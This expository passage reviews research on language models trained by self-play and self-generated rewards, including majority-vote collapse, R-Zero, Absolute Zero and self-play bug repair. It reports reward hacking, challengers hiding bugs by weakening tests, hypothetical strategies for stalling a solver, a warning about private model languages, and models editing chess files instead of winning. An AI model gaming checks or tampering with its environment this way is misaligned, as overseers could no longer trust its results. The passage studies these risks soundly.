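Developers can extend that region by collecting new comparisons as the model changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists retraining the reward model among the main remedies for overoptimisation. Ibarz and colleagues had found that Atari agents exploited frozen reward models, but that the exploitation did not last when the reward model kept learning. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for language models. If developers divide a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and retrain the reward model between them, the final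 gold score rises by β*d* log *k*. In the earlier example, with α = 1, β = 0.4 and a peak of 1.79, splitting the same distance into two rounds would raise the score to about 3.0.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption, and they expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short. Even if both assumptions hold, new rounds reduce only the losses that β describes. They do not change α, so the reward lost to ordinary noise in the reward model's scores stays the same.

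## Language models that set and judge their own tasks, 2024 to 2026

Collecting new human comparisons of model answers is expensive, and people may be unable to judge answers that require more knowledge than they have. Since 2024, researchers have therefore tried training language models on rewards that the models produce themselves, and sometimes on tasks the models write. Researchers often call this self-play.

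### Three sources of reward

In the simplest approach, a model grades its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the open model Llama 2 70B answer prompts and then score its answers according to grading instructions. Training made the high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model wrote and graded the next round. After three rounds, it outperformed Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Another language model judges the answers for that leaderboard, so a bias shared by both judges, such as one toward long answers, could raise the score without making the answers better.

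A second approach has the model answer a problem many times and rewards each answer that matches the most common one. This requires short final answers that a program can compare, as in mathematics.

In a third approach, one copy of the model, the challenger, writes problems for another, the solver. The challenger receives a higher reward when the solver struggles. Systems judge the solver's answers with a majority vote, a learned reward model or a program that runs code. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) also describes a system called SPICE, which takes its questions and reference answers from documents.

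Self-grading has the circularity that Samuel saw in his checkers program. If a model overrates some kind of answer, training makes it produce more answers of that kind, and the same model then grades the next round. Yuan and colleagues found that their model's grading improved along with its answers. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that the method neglects improving the judge, and that a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. A later method, meta-rewarding, also has the model judge its own judgements and trains it on the results, but still adds no information from outside the model.

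Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested a cruder form of self-grading that rewards a model for being confident in what it writes. Performance collapsed in every setting they tried.

### Agreement that rises while accuracy falls

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by majority vote, rewarding answers that matched the model's most common answer to each problem. At each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. With two of the three training sets, its accuracy on separate test problems rose about as high as it did with training on the correct answers.

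The third set, DAPO, contained about 17,000 harder problems. Test accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same point, agreement among the model's answers and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

The reason is that if all 32 answers to every problem are "0", they all match the majority and earn the maximum reward. Samuel had worried about the equivalent in checkers, a constant scoring function.

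Voting can also reinforce wrong answers before any such collapse. Suppose a model answers a problem with 12 half the time and with the correct answer, 15, 30% of the time. With enough samples, 12 wins the vote, so training makes 12 more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on one problem pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

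Other experiments found similar declines. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that performance with majority voting fell sharply on three Qwen models, while a method that also used rephrased questions stayed stable. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, voting helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining. One general-purpose model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

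Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Correct answers for 1% of the problems were enough to show when accuracy had peaked.
- **Fixed labels.** The starting model voted once on every problem, and training used those labels throughout. This was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse, and accuracy reached about the level of training with correct answers on the full set.

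Fixed labels can be as wrong as changing ones, but a model can't change them to match its answers. If it answers "0" to every question, it earns a reward only where the label is 0.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Voting works even though many of the labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at how training combines many problems into one update of the model's weights.

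Suppose each of 256 problems pushes the weights 1 unit in a direction that helps with all of them, and an error in its label pushes them 5 units in some unrelated direction. The useful pushes add up to 256 units. The errors mostly cancel, leaving about 5 × √256 = 80 units. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to 1,280 units, five times the useful total.

In five models, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, after correcting for sampling noise. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels did not change the direction. But the direction was lost when the same share of labels was flipped by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. A learned reward model also did measurably worse than voting, because it favours the same kinds of answer on every problem. This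 fits the overoptimisation curves for reward models.

Wilson and colleagues compared single updates, but over a whole run, training on correct answers still ended ahead. Their account also suggests that when voting works for hundreds of steps and then collapses, it is because the model has started giving the same answer to every problem, so its errors no longer point in unrelated directions.

### One round of R-Zero

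Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, combined voting with a challenger. They started with two copies of the same model and repeated these steps:

1. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. The program takes the most common answer as the label and calculates the share of answers that match it, *p*. The challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, which is highest when half the answers match. If six of the ten match, the reward is 0.8.
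3. The program subtracts a penalty for repetition. If a tenth of the questions in the batch belong to the same group of similar questions, the reward falls to 0.7. The challenger then trains on these rewards.
4. The updated challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those for which three to seven of the solver's ten answers match.
5. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. The next round begins with the updated solver.

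The challenger's reward is highest when the solver's answers are most divided, which is also when a majority vote tends to be least reliable. An ambiguous question can also receive as high a reward as a difficult one, because both can divide the answers.

To check the labels, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct.

| Round | Correct labels | First-round solver's accuracy on the questions | Average mathematics score of the 4-billion-parameter model |
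|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 59% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 53% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 47% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | – | 46.5 |

The questions became harder and the labels less accurate. The model's score on standard tests rose for three rounds and fell in the fourth. A model with 1.7 billion parameters peaked after the second round, and one with 0.6 billion peaked after the first. The worsening labels may have caused these declines, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

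### When a program checks the answers

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with Python. A single model acts as both challenger and solver. As challenger, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output.

For example, the program might sort a list and return the second item, which gives 3 for the list 4, 1, 3. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct a program from examples. Python checks the answer, and any input that produces 3 counts as correct. The challenger's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs, avoids certain unsafe packages and gives the same output twice.

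Training on tasks it had set itself raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems. Larger models gained more. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-chosen problems.

Training with a less reliable judge sometimes produced the better model. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero had higher average mathematics scores than Absolute Zero on all four models, despite its unreliable labels. One possible reason is that R-Zero trained on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on programming tasks.

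Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, applied self-play to mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They note that earlier self-play methods plateaued when given more computation. Their system adds a third role, the guide, in which the model scores each new problem on how clean it is and how relevant it is to theorems the solver has not yet proved. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

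The rules of a game can also supply the true outcome. *LongZero* (2026) notes that researchers have extended this kind of training to games. In SPIRAL, a 2025 system, a language model plays against copies of itself, and the rules decide who wins.

### Challengers that write bad tasks

Checking answers exactly does not ensure that the tasks are worth solving. When the judge is a learned model, both the tasks and the answers can deteriorate.

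Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, trained a model on open-ended requests, with a reward model scoring the answers. The challenger learned to write requests that lowered the score, and the solver learned to write answers that raised it. The requests became more demanding, but not always more useful. After 1,000 steps, one request was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre tank of air.

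In some experiments the exchanges degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver answered most requests in Python code, even when that was clearly unhelpful. In response, Kuba and colleagues had the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 for qualities such as clarity and usefulness, and added this rating to both players' rewards. They reported that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

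The final test results say less about this remedy. The model trained with the rating won 40.6% of comparisons against the starting model, and the one trained without it won 40.1%. Ordinary training on existing prompts gave 40.9%. (With ties counted separately, the starting model would win a third of comparisons against itself.)

Other challengers have needed similar restrictions. In *SCOPE* (2026), the challenger was supposed to write tasks about particular documents, but it wrote generic, unrelated ones when the researchers removed its quality checks. *J-Zero* (2026) warns that rewarding difficulty alone may lead to near-duplicate or malformed tasks. R-Zero's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8 without the penalty for repetition.

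### Self-play for software repair

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026, first released in December 2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues trained one model both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. As the challenger, the model changes the code so that some tests fail, then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. As the solver, it sees what the challenger changed in the tests and has to make the original tests pass. The system restores the test files before checking a repair, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. It also deletes the project's history, where the solver could have looked up the original code.

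Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than one trained on human-written issues and tests. The solver learned more when Wei and colleagues asked the challenger to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes. When they simply asked for a bug, the challenger tended to make trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1.

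The challenger's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed. A valid bug earns 1 − 1.8*s* if some attempts succeed and others fail, and −0.8 if all or none succeed. An invalid one earns −1. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the expected reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸.

The last term reflects the risk that all eight attempts to fix a very hard bug will fail. The expression peaks at *p* ≈ 0.26, while Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 0.2.

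### How a challenger could stop the solver from learning

Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable challenger could hold the solver at this success rate without teaching it anything. A challenger that controls the tests can write one that ignores the solver's repair and passes at random about a quarter of the time.

Requiring tests to give the same result every time would not prevent this. A test could calculate a number from the text of the repaired code and pass only if the number fell below some threshold. Each repair would then consistently pass or fail, but whether it passed would not depend on its quality. An exception could let the original code pass.

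If the challenger can't alter the tests, it can put the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code enough that the solver can't find it. The solver then can't raise its success rate, and the challenger keeps getting the maximum reward. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy, although they acknowledge that in the last version the solver could still lower the challenger's reward by making the program worse.

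A challenger with less freedom could adopt a "tunnel-vision" strategy, adjusting the difficulty of one narrow kind of task. It could set long multiplications, for example, and add digits as the solver improved. The solver would get better at multiplication but learn little else. The same strategy would work in Absolute Zero, even though Python checks every answer correctly.

A Go program earns reward by winning, whereas a challenger earns it by keeping the solver's success rate at a certain level, whether or not the solver can learn from its failures. In Pollack and Blair's meta-game, too, teacher and student could both do well while learning stopped.

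Wei and colleagues did not report seeing any of these strategies in training, and they note that a challenger might not find them without knowing how its own training works. Another experiment suggests that their challenger was far from maximising its reward. When they stopped rewarding it for the solver's success rate and checked only that its bugs were valid, the final results were almost as good. The system's success is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the challenger trained much harder on that reward.

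They propose limiting self-play by having the challenger draw on a large and varied collection of real code or documents and stay close to its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve natural language without continued human examples, since two copies of a model could develop an efficient language that people don't understand, much as Hanabi programs developed private codes.

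*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) draws tasks from a frozen generator instead of training a challenger, and gives more weight to those that the current solver finds difficult. The generator can't learn new exploits, but the weighting could still favour defective tasks that it happens to produce.

### What lasting progress seems to require

Systems with and without an exact check can do equally well over short runs, but a difference appears when training continues. On DAPO, training rewarded by correct answers kept improving after training rewarded by majority vote had collapsed. In R-Zero's longer test, all three model sizes had passed their peak by the fourth round, whereas Bailey and colleagues' proof system still benefited from self-play over 200 rounds. The DAPO experiment is the strongest evidence that the check matters, because it compared the two rewards on the same model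 and problems, while R-Zero and the proof system differ in many other ways.

The choice of tasks must also be tied to something outside the system. Bailey and colleagues had a perfect proof checker but still needed to steer the challenger towards unsolved theorems, and Wei and colleagues based their tasks on real software. A game such as Go doesn't need this outside source, because its rules define both the task and the result.

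### Altering the game instead of winning it

An exact check is useful only if the model can't tamper with it. In a 2025 study, Bondarenko and colleagues told reasoning models to win at chess against a strong engine. The models had access to the game's files and sometimes altered them instead of winning by legal play. Eurisko's H59 had likewise gained credit by editing the program's records.

The study used one artificial setting, so it can't show how common such behaviour is elsewhere. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight other settings, including sales, data entry and programming. All the leading models they tested exploited flaws in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited flaws 32% to 170% more often than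 the version it came from.

In the chess result, the flaw was in the set-up of the task rather than in a learned evaluator. The set-up let one of the players edit the record of the game, and the models did so.
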